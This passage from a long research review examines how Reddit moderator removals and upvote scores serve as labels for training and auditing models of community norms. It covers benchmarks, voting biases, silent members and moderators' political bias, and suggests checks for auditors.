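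Telling the classifier which subreddit a comment came from improved its predictions for every type of rule and raised F1 for incivility by 8 points. Some of the improvement comes from differences in how communities categorize violations, rather than disagreement about what is uncivil. For example, a moderator of r/classicwow removed a comment calling someone a "stupid idiot" under the rule "Be civil and respectful". That subreddit has no separate rule on harassment, so its name helped the classifier choose "incivility" over "harassment". Another community might have removed the same comment under a different rule.

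NormVio also provides little evidence about how well models transfer to new communities, because Park and colleagues divided their comments at random, so the same subreddits could appear in both training and test data. Samory, Pamfile and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Asking For It*, using models that read a comment together with the community's full list of rules and pick the rule it broke. Performance fell on unfamiliar communities and rules, but less than it did for earlier methods.

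Samory and colleagues also looked beyond Reddit to Lemmy, a network of volunteer-run forums that publishes its moderation logs. NormVio contains only removals that a moderator chose to explain in public. Lemmy's logs cover every removal, though the researchers kept only those with a stated reason and surviving English text. Rules that mention hate speech accounted for about 25% of the Lemmy removals and 4% of those in NormVio. The platforms and the wording of their rules also differ, so NormVio's restriction to publicly explained removals can't account for the whole gap, but an auditor still shouldn't treat its proportions as typical of all removals.

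*PluRule* (Kachwala, Truong and colleagues, 2026) presents a harder test, built from 13,371 violations in 1,989 subreddits. It pairs each violation with a comment from the same discussion that no moderator had acted on. A model sees one comment at a time and must pick the broken rule or answer that no rule was broken, so always giving the second answer scores 50%. GPT-5.2, which newer models have since overtaken, scored 58%. It did better on civility (69%) and self-promotion (63%) than on relevance (44%) and low-effort comments (43%).

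Not all of GPT-5.2's errors were failures to understand the community. In r/santamonica, a user told another "You must work for Dell" and called a third person an "a-hole". GPT-5.2 chose the rule about respecting others, but the moderator had cited one against calling people paid shills. The data also has weaknesses. Kachwala and colleagues matched comments from before March 2023 to rules from November 2025. Of the 672,493 moderator comments they matched to a rule, only about 2% led to a usable example, mostly because posts or accounts had disappeared.

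Evidence on whether written rules help a model is mixed. When Kim and colleagues gave ChatGPT a subreddit's rules, its AUROC was 0.63, compared with 0.72 when they gave it only the subreddit's name, although the two prompts also asked slightly different questions. Xin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Community Rules Be Reflected in Online Content Moderation*, found that rules helped when they trained a classifier on both the rules and past removals from fashion and gaming subreddits. Past decisions may supply what the rules leave out. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* by Mazzoni and Failla (2026), the model Jev generally chose the right rule more often when it was also given similar past decisions, which for Reddit came from the same subreddit. A second model, Laya, benefited less consistently.

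Another way to stop a model from treating one community's norms as universal is to vary the rules while keeping the comment the same. *GMP* (2026) includes rule sets that permit insults, so that a model has to accept a comment it would normally reject. Real communities also differ in this way. For example, Kachwala and colleagues point out that r/RoastMe encourages satirical insults about people's appearance.

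### Removals in German, French and Spanish

Ye and colleagues collected 1.8 million comments from 56 subreddits over three weeks. They trained classifiers on the English comments and tested them on three German, three French and two Spanish subreddits. The table shows AUROC for a multilingual model and for an English model applied to translated comments.

| Test language | Multilingual model | English model with translation |
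|---|---|---|
| English | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| German | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| French | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Spanish | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The classifiers didn't work well in any language, and their performance in the other languages was about the same as in English. The French figures are uncertain because moderators removed only about 115 of the 49,780 French comments.

The English classifier may transfer to German, French and Spanish mostly because some norms, such as those against personal attacks, are widely shared. This doesn't establish that the four language communities share their norms in general. Ye and colleagues used all the German, French and Spanish data for testing, so nobody knows how well a classifier trained on German moderators' decisions would have done. If it had reached 0.85, the English classifier would be missing much of what German moderators care about.

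Offensiveness explains little about which comments moderators removed in any of these languages. Annotators judged 72% of a sample of removed comments inoffensive, compared with 80% of comments that stayed up. But all the annotators lived in North America, so they may have missed some of what would offend a reader in Germany or Argentina.

Combining similar communities had mixed results. Adding r/islam to r/judaism raised one classifier's AUROC from 0.62 to 0.68, but adding r/christianity didn't raise it further. Combining r/naruto with r/anime lowered another classifier's AUROC from 0.64 to 0.31. Removals from one subreddit may therefore not suit another, even when their topics are similar.

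### Checks for an auditor

An auditor should begin by counting removals by community, language and month, and comparing these counts with the total number of comments posted. In the data that Xin and colleagues collected, moderators had removed 35% of fashion posts and 13% of gaming posts. Many datasets include equal numbers of removed and kept items, which hides such differences. The removed and kept items should also cover the same dates. Kim and colleagues took their removed comments from ten months but their kept comments from only two, so a classifier could have learned to recognise news stories instead of violations.

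The auditor should next check how each label came about, separating authors' deletions, bot removals, thread-wide removals and individual human decisions as far as the records allow, and look again some weeks later for reversals. The auditor should also compare removals whose text survives with those whose text is missing, by subreddit, date and how long they stayed up. If those with missing text were removed much faster, the dataset probably lacks many of the bots' decisions.

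Someone has to read a sample of comments to find violations that moderators overlooked, because counting can't reveal them. An auditor could give a community's moderators 200 removed and 200 kept comments, with the surrounding discussion but without the original decisions, and ask which they would remove and under which rule. If they would remove 20 of the kept comments, about 10% of the "acceptable" labels are doubtful. This tests the data only against the moderators' own norms, which may reflect their politics and may differ from those of other members.

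To test a trained classifier, the auditor should hold out whole communities instead of random comments and report results for each community separately. Testing the classifier on harmless sentences that mention moderators, nationalities or ethnic groups will show whether it reacts to the words alone. The auditor should also run identical comments under different subreddit names, including pairs with opposite rules, such as r/askdocs and r/bodyweightfitness. If the classifier gives medical advice the same score in both, it has not learned how their norms differ.

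## What upvotes record

Removals show what a community's moderators won't accept, but not which of the remaining comments its members like. Developers use scores to measure that. But a comment's score also depends on how many people saw it, when they saw it and how others had already voted. If a developer treats scores purely as approval, the model will learn some of these effects along with the community's norms.

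### What highly upvoted comments have in common

Goyal, Lambert and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values*, looked for the positive counterpart of the norms that Chandrasekharan and colleagues had found in removed comments. They used 80 of the same 100 subreddits and sampled 100 comments from 2016 and 100 from 2022 in each, for a total of 16,000. Every sampled comment scored above the 95th percentile for its subreddit.

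The researchers gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, each comment, the comment it replied to, and the subreddit's description. The prompt stated that the comment had received many upvotes and asked for up to three keywords that might explain them. It allowed the answer "N/A" if the comment seemed to deserve downvotes instead. The researchers then merged similar keywords, first with a clustering algorithm and then by hand, which left 64 values for 2016 and 72 for 2022, including "N/A".

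They then sorted the values into macro, meso and micro by the number of subreddits that showed them. In 2016, only three values appeared in at least 60 of the 80 subreddits: being humorous, relatable and concise. Most appeared in far fewer. Inclusivity appeared in 14 subreddits and resilience in seven. Communities' values also changed over time. r/2007scape, a forum for the online game Old School RuneScape, had "agreement" among its values in 2016 but not in 2022, when "critical perspective" was new to the list.

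Two annotators checked 160 of the comments and found that 77% of the values GPT-4o had named were present. Some results depend on the model, though. With GPT-4o, conciseness was no longer a macro value in 2022, but it still was when the researchers repeated the analysis with Google's Gemma 3.

GPT-4o found humor in 51% of the 2016 comments and 34% of those from 2022. In 2016 it found some in every subreddit, even r/AskHistorians, where moderators remove jokes. The moderators may have missed a few jokes, or the model may have counted a dry aside in a serious answer as humor. More importantly, the researchers didn't extract values from low-scoring comments. If half of the low-scoring comments are funny too, humor doesn't explain why the other comments scored highly.

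The model returned "N/A" for 135 upvoted comments, mostly because it classified them as offensive or as personal attacks. Using a chatbot to explain upvotes may therefore make what people reward look more respectable than it is. The model could also have labeled some comments that users upvoted for mocking an outsider simply as "humor".

Existing tools for finding desirable comments mostly measure prosocial behaviour, such as politeness. Goyal and colleagues tested a combined measure of politeness, agreement and supportiveness on up to 5,000 comments per subreddit and year. In 76% of the subreddits with a statistically clear result in 2016, and 82% in 2022, more prosocial comments were less likely to score highly. r/science was a strong exception in 2016.

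The researchers also report that such measures miss 82% of the values on average. They counted a value as missed if the measure rated fewer than 25% of the comments showing it as highly prosocial. By that test, the measure missed 50 of the 64 values in 2016 (78%) and 62 of the 72 in 2022 (86%). These figures depend on the cutoff for "highly prosocial", which was more than one standard deviation above the mean. Only about 16% of all comments would pass that cutoff if the scores followed a bell curve, so a value could be more prosocial than average and still count as missed.

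### Separating how a comment is written from what it says

Polite comments might score well because people like politeness, or because polite users also give better answers. Park, Li and colleagues (2024), in *VALUESCOPE*, tried to separate such explanations by changing a comment's style while keeping its content. They studied 13 subreddits about gender, politics, science and finance.

A language model writes five versions of a real comment, ranging, for example, from very toxic to very supportive. Filters discard about a third of the versions, mainly those that read badly or change the meaning. A second model then measures how supportive each remaining version is. A third model, trained on real scores from one subreddit, predicts the score each version would get there under the same post at the same time. The difference between two versions' predicted scores is the estimated effect of the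 change in style.

The researchers give the example of "ty!", which the first model might rewrite as "thank you". If the rewrite raises the comment's formality from 0.2 to 0.4 and its predicted score from 2 to 5, the method attributes the 3-point increase to the added formality. Repeating this for thousands of comments gives a curve of predicted approval at each level of formality.

The curves differ even between closely related communities. Users answer scientific questions in r/askscience, and r/shittyaskscience is a parody of it. Both communities prefer supportive comments to toxic ones, but the preference is stronger in r/askscience.

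However, no Reddit user voted on the rewritten comments. Given pairs of real comments, the prediction models picked the one with the higher score about 74% of the time. They may do worse on rewrites, because r/shittyaskscience is mostly sarcastic and gives a model few serious comments to learn from. Annotators who knew the topics thought 71% of the rewrites were suitable to post, compared with 91% of the originals. Making a sarcastic comment sincere can also remove the joke, so what looks like an effect of tone may be an effect of humor. An auditor could use ValueScope to find differences between communities, but should confirm them by asking members.

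### Predicting what a community will upvote

In *VASTU*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can recognise the comments that a particular community likes. Their benchmark has 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits about games, science, politics, advice and general questions. For each subreddit, they labelled 2,500 comments with scores above the 95th percentile "high" and 2,500 with scores below the 70th "low", leaving out those in between.

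Using percentiles makes subreddits of different sizes comparable, since a score of 50 might be ordinary in one and exceptional in another. The cut-offs come from the study of 16,000 comments, which found that scores barely rise up to the 70th percentile and climb steeply from about the 95th. "Low" therefore covers most of what people post, including comments that hardly anyone voted on. It means that a comment wasn't popular, not that people disapproved of it. (An appendix to *VASTU* calls the low group the bottom 30%, which contradicts the main text, so anyone reusing the labels should check them.)

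The table shows how well different methods ranked high-scoring comments above low-scoring ones. DialogRPT is an older model that predicts Reddit scores in general. Gemma 3 is a small language model that the researchers trained further on examples from the benchmark. ModernBERT is an encoder, which turns text into numbers for classification and doesn't write replies.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Ranking the least toxic comments highest | 0.45 |
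| DialogRPT | 0.59 |
| Best prompted model: GPT-4o, given the subreddit's description and the comment being answered | 0.62 |
| Gemma 3, given the same context | 0.71 |
| ModernBERT, trained on all 15 subreddits together | 0.73 |
| ModernBERT, trained on each subreddit separately | 0.74 |

Ranking by low toxicity did slightly worse than guessing, so a developer can't use the absence of toxicity as a substitute for approval. The result doesn't show that these communities reward cruelty, because a toxicity detector may also react to friendly swearing.

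Separate training improved ModernBERT's AUROC by only 0.01, while results varied between communities by about 0.04. For removals, Kim and colleagues found a gap of 0.10 between single-subreddit and pooled classifiers. The 15 communities may still like different things, however. Each separate model was trained on about 4,000 comments and the pooled model on 60,000, so the separate models did at least as well with a fifteenth of the data. The pooled model could also have inferred the subreddit from a comment's subject and applied local norms without having the name as input. In a simpler classifier, polite and supportive language raised the predicted chance of a high score in advice subreddits but lowered it in those about games, science and politics.

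With basic instructions, the prompted models instead rejected more than 80% of the high comments. The researchers read 150 of GPT-4o's mistakes and found that it often dismissed short jokes as low effort, penalised casual swearing and missed a community's in-jokes. It also accepted authoritative-sounding but incorrect answers in expert communities such as r/AskHistorians. Prompting the models to reason step by step or consider a list of human values cut the rejection rate for high comments by almost 30 percentage points, but hardly improved AUROC.

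The design of the test probably caused some of the misses. The models had to judge whether a comment was in the top 5% of its subreddit, but half of the test comments were in that group. A model that took the 5% literally would answer yes too rarely, even if it was good at predicting what the community liked. The prompted models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, all well behind today's best models, and the comments date from May 2016 to February 2017. The 80% figure may not hold for newer models or for what these communities like today.

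The cut-offs affect every method's results. The separately trained ModernBERT models reached 0.79 when the researchers counted only the top 1% of comments as high, and 0.70 when they counted the top 10%. A model that had to rank all comments, including those the benchmark leaves out, would probably do worse. Since these models use only text, they can't predict the part of a score that comes from luck or timing.

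### Early votes

An early upvote may itself raise a comment's final score. Observing popular comments can't establish this, because good comments also tend to attract upvotes early. Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor therefore ran a randomized experiment, which *Science* published in 2013. They randomly gave comments on an unnamed news-aggregation site an artificial upvote, an artificial downvote, or no vote. Over five months, the experiment covered 101,281 comments, according to MIT News.

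The next person to see an artificially upvoted comment was 32% more likely to upvote it than an untreated one. If 5% of viewers would normally upvote a comment, 6.6% would do so after the artificial upvote. Final ratings were 25% higher on average, and the comments were 30% more likely to reach a very high rating. An artificial downvote attracted more downvotes, but it also led other users to correct it with upvotes, and the two effects cancelled out.

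In his own summary, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, Taylor (2013) writes that people's opinions changed at least to some extent, and that the study found little evidence that the extra vote simply drew in people who vote positively. The effect appeared for politics, business, and culture and society, but not for economics, IT or general news. Moral questions weren't a separate category, but forums that display a running tally of verdicts on people's behaviour could influence later voters in a similar way.

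Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran a similar experiment on Reddit. Between September 2013 and January 2014, their program randomly upvoted, downvoted or ignored about 93,000 new posts and 96,000 new comments, and checked the scores four days later. Excluding the program's own vote, an upvote raised the final scores of posts by 11% on average and a downvote lowered them by 5%. An upvote had no clear effect on the average final score of comments, but a downvote lowered it by 37%.

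The results from the two sites may differ because the sites order comments differently. The site in the first experiment listed them by time, so votes didn't move them. Reddit orders them by votes and, at the time, showed only the top 200 by default, so one downvote could hide a comment in a busy discussion before anyone could offset it with an upvote. An early vote on Reddit can therefore change both what people think of a comment and whether they see it, and the experiment can't separate these effects.

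### Position, timing and audience

People vote mostly on what they see first. *Consumers and Curators* (2017) tracked how volunteers used Reddit and found that they were about four times as likely to interact with the top post in a list as with the tenth. *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators* (2015) estimated that views fall exponentially with position on both Reddit and Hacker News, a similar site for technology news. *Top Comment or Flop Comment?* (2020) found that the number of upvotes a comment received on the *Guardian* newspaper's website was also correlated with its place in the order of posting.

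For *Content Quality vs. Attention Allocation*, Ye, Grogan and colleagues (2024) collected 3.2 million replies to posts in 11 mental-health subreddits and had a GPT-4 model rate each reply from 1 to 10 on seven qualities, including relevance and empathy. Replies from the first half hour had lower ratings than those from the next half hour, but earlier replies received more upvotes. Across all replies, the correlation between a reply's rank by upvotes and its rated quality was only 0.08 in absolute value.

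Early replies have more time to collect votes, so the researchers simulated voters who arrived at a steady rate and chose at random among the replies already posted. The earliest replies still got more votes, but their lead was smaller than in the real data. The rest of their advantage probably comes from their position near the top of the page. When two replies have equal scores, Reddit also puts the older one first. When the researchers broke these ties at random instead, the top tenth of replies had a higher average rating than the next tenth, rather than a lower one. These results all rely on a chatbot's ratings of the replies, and the people asking for help might have rated them differently.

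The size of the audience matters as well. If *N* people read a comment, a share *a* of them upvote it and a share *b* downvote it, its expected score is

*N*(*a* − *b*)

The comment about taking off shoes had 1,200 readers, 41 upvotes and 19 downvotes, for a score of 22. With 12,000 readers voting in the same proportions, it would have scored 220. Suppose another comment in the same subreddit had only 120 readers, 12 upvotes and no downvotes, for a score of 12. A reward model trained on scores would learn to rate the shoe comment higher, even though almost a third of its voters downvoted it and nobody downvoted the other. Using percentiles within a subreddit doesn't solve this, because one discussion can have a hundred times as many readers as another.

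Some differences in score come from the kind of contribution or from who wrote it. In *The Language of Approval*, Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan (2025) compared 11 million Reddit posts, controlling for subreddit, timing and the author's history. Posts that invited broad discussion had about 43% higher odds of a high score than narrow requests for help, and newcomers had about 6% lower odds than established users. The study was observational, so unmeasured differences could explain part of these gaps. Few people would say that asking for help is less acceptable than starting a discussion, but a model that learns norms from scores might treat it that way.

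*Identifying the social signals that drive online discussions* (Horne, Adalı and Sikdar, 2017) analysed discussions from 2013 and found that users with flair, a badge beside the username that can indicate expertise, often wrote the top comments. This held even where users could choose their own flair. Users with flair may have written better comments, or voters may have trusted the badge. Researchers can't separate these explanations using a dataset that contains only text and votes, and a model trained on it may learn to associate the wording with votes that the badge attracted.

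### What an auditor can infer from a high score

A high score shows that a fair number of people saw a comment and that more of them upvoted it than downvoted it. An auditor can infer more if the comment also outscored others that had a similar chance to collect votes. *Talking to the crowd* (2015) made such comparisons by ranking ten consecutive comments posted within a short time in the same discussion. If one scored 200 and the rest scored under 10, timing and topic are unlikely to be the main reasons, although a lucky early vote or a well-known author might be.

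The score doesn't show that most members agree with the comment, because most readers don't vote. It also doesn't show why people upvoted it. A developer could perhaps defend labeling the shoe comment "acceptable" for its subreddit, but would need evidence about the voters' reasons to label it "morally right".

A low score supports even weaker conclusions. In Glenski and Weninger's experiment, most comments never received a vote, and treating them as rejected would teach a model to treat overlooked comments as wrong. Comments with a score below zero are better examples of disapproval, but some may have that score because their first vote happened to be a downvote. If a dataset has only "high" and "low" labels, an auditor should ask for the original scores and posting times, then check how many of the low comments had no votes or arrived after most readers had left.

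The best way to find out how much of a score reflects approval is to ask members. An auditor could choose 100 pairs of comments, each pair from the same discussion, and show them to members in random order without scores or usernames. Members would say which comment they would rather upvote and whether they found it funny, useful or right. If they chose the higher-scoring comment in only 55 pairs, the scores would predict these members' preferences little better than chance. If they chose it in 90 pairs, but usually because it was funny, the scores would measure approval well but be weak evidence of moral norms.

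For a larger dataset, a model's predictions can help an auditor choose which comments to read. In *Mind Your Ps and Qs*, Lambert, Mok and colleagues (2025) gave five moderators a tool that predicts how well a community will receive a comment. The moderators compared the predictions with the actual votes and used the mismatches to find good comments that others had overlooked. An auditor could likewise read the comments with a high predicted score but a low actual one. This won't reveal a preference that affects all the votes, because the model will have learned it too.

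On other platforms, an auditor needs to find out how the site orders comments and whether people see the current score before they vote. Either detail can change how much a single early vote matters.

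## Who moderates, who votes and who stays silent

Votes and removals come from a small part of a forum's audience. To learn whether they represent the views of the rest of the audience, an auditor has to find out who voted, who moderated, and whether the people who did neither think differently. Surveys describe Reddit's American users fairly well and its moderators only partly, but outsiders know very little about its voters.

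### Reddit's users and its unknown voters

In the United States, 26% of adults say they use Reddit, up from 18% in 2021, according to *Americans' Social Media Use 2025* (Gottfried and Park, 2025). The figure comes from a survey of 5,022 adults conducted between February and June 2025. Before 2023 the pollsters interviewed people only by phone, so some of the rise may come from the change of method. Men, adults under 30 and Democrats are more likely than others to use the site. About 40% of college graduates use it, compared with 28% of people with some college education and 15% of those with a high school diploma or less.

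These percentages show what share of each group uses Reddit, but an auditor usually needs each group's share of Reddit's users. Pew Research Center's *Demographic profiles of regular social media news consumers in the United States* (2025) gives that share among people who regularly get news on a given site, based on an August 2025 survey. The party figures include people who only lean towards a party.

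| Share of regular news users who are | Reddit | Facebook | X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 67% | 40% | 67% |
| Aged 18–29 | 39% | 21% | 35% |
| Aged 30–49 | 46% | 40% | 34% |
| Aged 65 or over | 2% | 16% | 9% |
| College graduates | 41% | 26% | 36% |
| Democrats | 63% | 46% | 42% |
| Republicans | 34% | 50% | 56% |

Suppose that 70% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans would approve of a comment. If all of each site's news users voted on it, approval would be about 56% on Reddit, 49% on Facebook and 47% on X, excluding the few who lean towards neither party. The comment would look popular on Reddit and slightly unpopular on Facebook and X, even though each party's approval rate is the same on all three sites.

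People who get news on Reddit may differ from those who go there for recipes or games, but frequent users are also mostly men. Morning Consult, a polling company, reports that 63% of people who use the site at least several times a week are men and 37% are women. Individual subreddits can be much more lopsided, as r/AskHistorians was in its 2016 census. Both Pew surveys cover only Americans, leaving out the 57% of Reddit's daily visitors who live elsewhere.

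None of these figures describe voters, who are anonymous. The surveys also count people who never log in and so can't vote. Frequent users probably cast more of the votes, but outsiders can't check this.

### How unequal voting distorts approval

Even if a subreddit's readers matched the public perfectly, its votes might not, because people who like a comment may be more willing to vote than people who dislike it. Let *p* now be the share of a comment's readers who approve of it. Approvers upvote it at rate *a* and disapprovers downvote it at rate *d*. If *N* people read the comment, it gets *Npa* upvotes and *N*(1 − *p*)*d* downvotes. *N* cancels out, and the share of votes that are upvotes is

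*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*d*)

Suppose 1,000 people read a comment, and 400 approve of it while 600 disapprove. If 15% of the approvers vote, they cast 60 upvotes. If only 5% of the disapprovers vote, they cast 30 downvotes. Approval among voters is then 67% (60 of 90), although only 40% of all readers approve. The comment also has a score of 30, and a developer might label it "good" even though most readers disliked it. If 10% of each group had voted, the comment would have had 40 upvotes, 60 downvotes and a score of −20.

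In terms of odds, the ratio of upvotes to downvotes equals the ratio of approvers to disapprovers, multiplied by *a*/*d*. In the example, approvers are three times as likely to vote, so a ratio of 2 to 3 becomes 2 to 1. If both sides vote at the same rate, low turnout adds random error but no bias. In a subreddit that switches off downvotes, *d* is zero, and observed approval is 100% whatever the readers think.

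An auditor can also run the calculation backwards. If *u* is the observed share of upvotes and *k* is *a*/*d*, then true approval is

*u* / (*u* + *k*(1 − *u*))

Observed approval of the comment about taking off shoes was 68%. The table shows what its readers might really have thought.

| How readily approvers voted, compared with disapprovers | True approval |
|---|---|
| Half as readily | 81% |
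| Equally | 68% |
| Twice as readily | 52% |
| Three times as readily | 42% |

Votes alone can't show which row is right. Narrowing the range requires asking readers who didn't vote what they thought of the comment. Until then, an auditor could report the whole range, or at least how large *k* must be to reverse the label. For the shoe comment, that value is about 2.2, which isn't extreme.

### Why people keep quiet

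The same arithmetic works for posts if *a* and *d* are the rates at which two sides post. Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2025), in *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, compared the news links on r/politics with the views of its active members. They classified 74.4% of the links as liberal, while 58.6% of the members called themselves liberal. If unequal posting explained the whole difference, liberals would have to post links at about twice the rate of other members. But judging a link by its source is crude, since a conservative may post an article from a liberal newspaper to complain about it.

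The researchers' main study asked why some members stay silent. The "spiral of silence" is the theory that people hide opinions they believe to be unpopular, which makes those opinions look rarer and discourages others from sharing them. To test it, the researchers needed topics that would divide a community without breaking its rules. Existing posts leave out whatever people were afraid to write, so they had a language model propose topics and asked members to check them. They then collected 439 survey responses from members of 12 political and social subreddits.

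Respondents who thought they were in the minority kept silent 72.1% of the time. They were about half as likely to post their opinion as people who thought they were in the majority. Respondents were also less likely to upvote posts that expressed minority opinions, so votes don't make up for the missing posts. People were more willing to share a minority view in subreddits they considered diverse, and less willing where moderation was stricter. These findings rely on self-reports and on respondents' beliefs about what the majority thought, which may have been wrong.

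Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025) observed participants' behavior directly in *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*. They recruited 520 US participants through advertisements on Reddit and assigned them at random to six private subreddits. For four weeks in June and July 2024, the researchers posted 20 political issues in each subreddit for members to discuss. They also surveyed everyone beforehand and then weekly, so they could study members who never wrote anything, whom researchers usually can't observe.

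The 331 participants who commented did so 17 times each on average, and one wrote 114 comments. Lurkers, defined as people who answered at least one weekly survey but never commented, saw their group as more toxic and polarized and less respectful and knowledgeable than commenters did. They also found the discussions less enjoyable and less constructive. Because the surveys took place during the discussions, staying out of a discussion may have worsened some people's view of it, rather than a poor view keeping them from commenting.

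Among those who commented, men, people with a strong interest in politics and people who said they often commented online wrote the most. Surprisingly, so did people who thought the discussions were toxic and the group was polarized and ignorant. The hostility that kept some people from writing a first comment seems to have left others undeterred or even encouraged them. A model trained on such discussions would learn mostly from people who tolerate hostility.

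Commenters who felt further from their group's opinions wrote more comments, a result that fits poorly with the spiral of silence. Disagreement might silence many people but provoke a few into commenting more. Either way, an auditor can't assume that the majority always speaks more readily, and *k* could be above 1 for one comment and below 1 for the next.

Age, sex, education and other demographic traits did not significantly predict who lurked, which limits what demographic weights can correct. Suppose women are half of a subreddit's readers but write a third of its comments. Counting each woman's comments more heavily would correct the gender imbalance, but the extra weight would go to women who tolerate hostile discussions, and those who left in disgust would still be missing. The study was fairly small, so it may have missed modest differences between lurkers and others.

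The experiment tested two ways to even out participation. In two of the subreddits, participants earned $2 for each day on which they wrote at least one serious comment. In two others, the researchers reminded members to stay civil and on topic, and turned on some of Reddit's built-in filters. The last two subreddits received neither treatment. Payment spread the comments only slightly more evenly across members, and the reminders had no detectable effect. Neither treatment made the comments less toxic, though their average toxicity was only 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, which left little to improve. The researchers think that enforcing the civility rules, for instance by removing toxic comments, might have worked better than reminders did.

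Votes may also influence who keeps writing. Participants whose earlier comments scored well tended to comment more the next day. If voters favour one side, its members may then write more of the comments that people vote on later. This part of the study was not randomized, so the pattern may instead have arisen because keen commenters wrote comments that other people liked.

The participants were mostly liberal and well educated, and the researchers paid them to take part. Silence is probably more common in an ordinary subreddit, where nobody has signed up to discuss anything. Oswald and colleagues leave open whether their findings hold on other platforms, in other countries or for subjects other than politics. They measured who commented, not who voted. Lurkers can vote without commenting, so they may have more influence on scores than on the text.

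### Moderators' politics

Moderators' politics matter too, because moderators can overrule the voters. Huang, Choi and Wan (2024), in *Politically biased moderation drives echo chamber formation*, examined whether moderators remove more comments from political opponents. The study covered more than 600 million comments from over a hundred local subreddits, and the removed comments alone came from 1.2 million users, according to Çıtak (2024) in *Study reveals Reddit moderators are censoring opposing views in Subreddits*.

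Few people state their politics on Reddit, so the researchers inferred them using natural language processing, which finds patterns in what people write, and network analysis, which uses the connections between people or communities. On a scale from 0 (staunch Republican) to 100 (staunch Democrat), users averaged 58 and moderators 62.

An average gap of four points can hide larger gaps within individual subreddits. If moderators stood 20 points to the left of their users in half the subreddits and 12 points to the right in the other half, the average gap would still be four points. An auditor should therefore compare moderators with users in each subreddit.

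Huang and colleagues found that moderators were "significantly more likely" to remove comments whose politics differed from their own. With hundreds of millions of comments, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant, so this wording shows the direction of the bias but not its size. An auditor can't use it to estimate how many opposing comments are missing from a dataset. Huang told Godfrey (2024), in *U-M study explores how political bias in content moderation on social media*, that the bias was not limited to any one side.

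The researchers also compared similar users and found that having comments removed led people to write less about politics in the same subreddit afterward. Recovering the text of removed comments can't correct for this, because the later comments were never written. The researchers then simulated moderation without the bias and concluded that biased removals make subreddits more politically uniform.

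Huang told Godfrey that users also moderate one another on Facebook, TikTok, Instagram, YouTube and X, for example in groups or in the comments under their own posts. Bias could therefore arise there too, but the study measured it only on Reddit.

### Whether opponents break more rules

Moderators might remove more comments from political opponents even if they judge all comments by the same standard, because people who enter a hostile forum to argue may be ruder than people who are among friends. Suppose that 10% of the comments that agree with a moderator's politics break a rule, compared with 15% of those that disagree. The moderator removes 80% of the comments that break a rule and, by mistake, 2% of the others, whatever their politics. The removal rates are then 9.8% for agreeing comments and 13.7% for opposing ones, so opposing comments are about 40% more likely to be removed.

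There is some evidence that political camps differ in how often they break rules. *Mapping Election Toxicity on Social Media across Issue, Ideology, and Psychosocial Dimensions* (2026) found that right-leaning election posts were more often toxic than left-leaning ones on most issues, while neutral posts were the least toxic. Left-leaning moderators could therefore remove more comments from the right even if they enforced a civility rule evenly. The difference in toxicity alone wouldn't explain why right-leaning moderators remove more comments from the left, unless people on both sides become ruder when outnumbered.

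On YouTube, rule-breaking seems to account for the difference in comment moderation between left- and right-leaning videos. In *Reasoning About Political Bias in Content Moderation*, Jiang et al. found that comments under both were equally likely to disappear after controlling for hate speech and how extreme the videos were. But they didn't examine the politics of moderators or commenters, so they could have missed a moderator who deleted opponents' comments under both kinds of video.

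An experiment described in the science magazine Nautilus comes closer to isolating the effect of the moderator's own politics. Participants decided which political comments to delete, and some opinions appeared in both a crude and a milder version. Participants who saw their political cause as part of their identity deleted almost 30% of the comments they disagreed with, but only about 16% of those they agreed with. Those less attached to their cause deleted about 20% of each. If the opposing comments had simply been ruder, the second group should have deleted more of them too.

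That makes political bias hard to dismiss, at least among committed partisans, and people who volunteer to run a political forum may well be committed. But the participants were not moderating a community they had to look after. Both explanations are probably partly right for Reddit, but the removal rates can't show how much each contributes.

An auditor could test a subreddit by showing its moderators pairs of comments that are identical except for the politician's name. If they would remove "Only an idiot would vote for her" when it is about one candidate but keep it when it is about the other, the insult alone doesn't explain the removal. But some forums openly ban opposing views, and their removals would follow the rules and still be politically one-sided.

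A classifier can also learn bias from impartial removals. If removed comments express opposing opinions more often than the comments left up, as in the example of the impartial moderator, the classifier may learn to flag polite comments that express those opinions.

### How much say members should have

Moderators may differ from members in more than their politics. In *What Makes Online Communities ‘Better’?*, Weld, Zhang and Althoff (2022) surveyed 2,769 Reddit users about nine values, including the quality of a community's content, its safety, and democracy, which they defined as community input into moderators' decisions. Respondents rated how their subreddit was doing on each value, said whether they wanted more or less of it, and ranked all nine by importance.

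Moderators rated their communities as less democratic than other members of the same communities did, at 5.57 compared with 6.51 on an 11-point scale. They also considered democracy less important, ranking it 7.22 on average among nine values, where 1 is the most important, compared with 5.84 for other members.

According to the paper, moderators and other members both want their communities to be more democratic on average, but moderators want a smaller increase. On a scale from −1 (less democracy) to 1 (more), moderators averaged 0.15 and other members 0.35. The paper's statement that moderators want their communities to be 56.7% less democratic than other members do refers to this gap. Moderators were also more than twice as likely as other members to want less democracy.

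Moderators also ranked safety higher than other members did, and were more eager to improve it. This could be because they read the worst comments, and it might lead them to remove borderline insults that most members would tolerate. Members disagreed more about how safe their community was than about any other value, and the researchers suspect that people who have suffered abuse see its safety differently. If so, a moderator who is stricter than the average member may be closer in opinion to the members whom the rule protects.

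The responses covered 2,151 subreddits, but only 404 had three or more responses. The survey is therefore better suited to comparing moderators with other members in general than to describing any one community. The researchers recruited through advertisements, private messages, moderators' inboxes and a subreddit for people who like surveys, so the respondents were probably more engaged than the average user.

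### Agreeing with the rules but not the removals

It matters more to an auditor whether members would have removed the same comments as their moderators than whether they share the moderators' general values. Koshy, Bajpai and colleagues (2023) asked members this directly in *Measuring User-Moderator Alignment on r/ChangeMyView*, a study of a subreddit where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The researchers approached the moderators of 20 subreddits, and only r/ChangeMyView's agreed to share their private logs.

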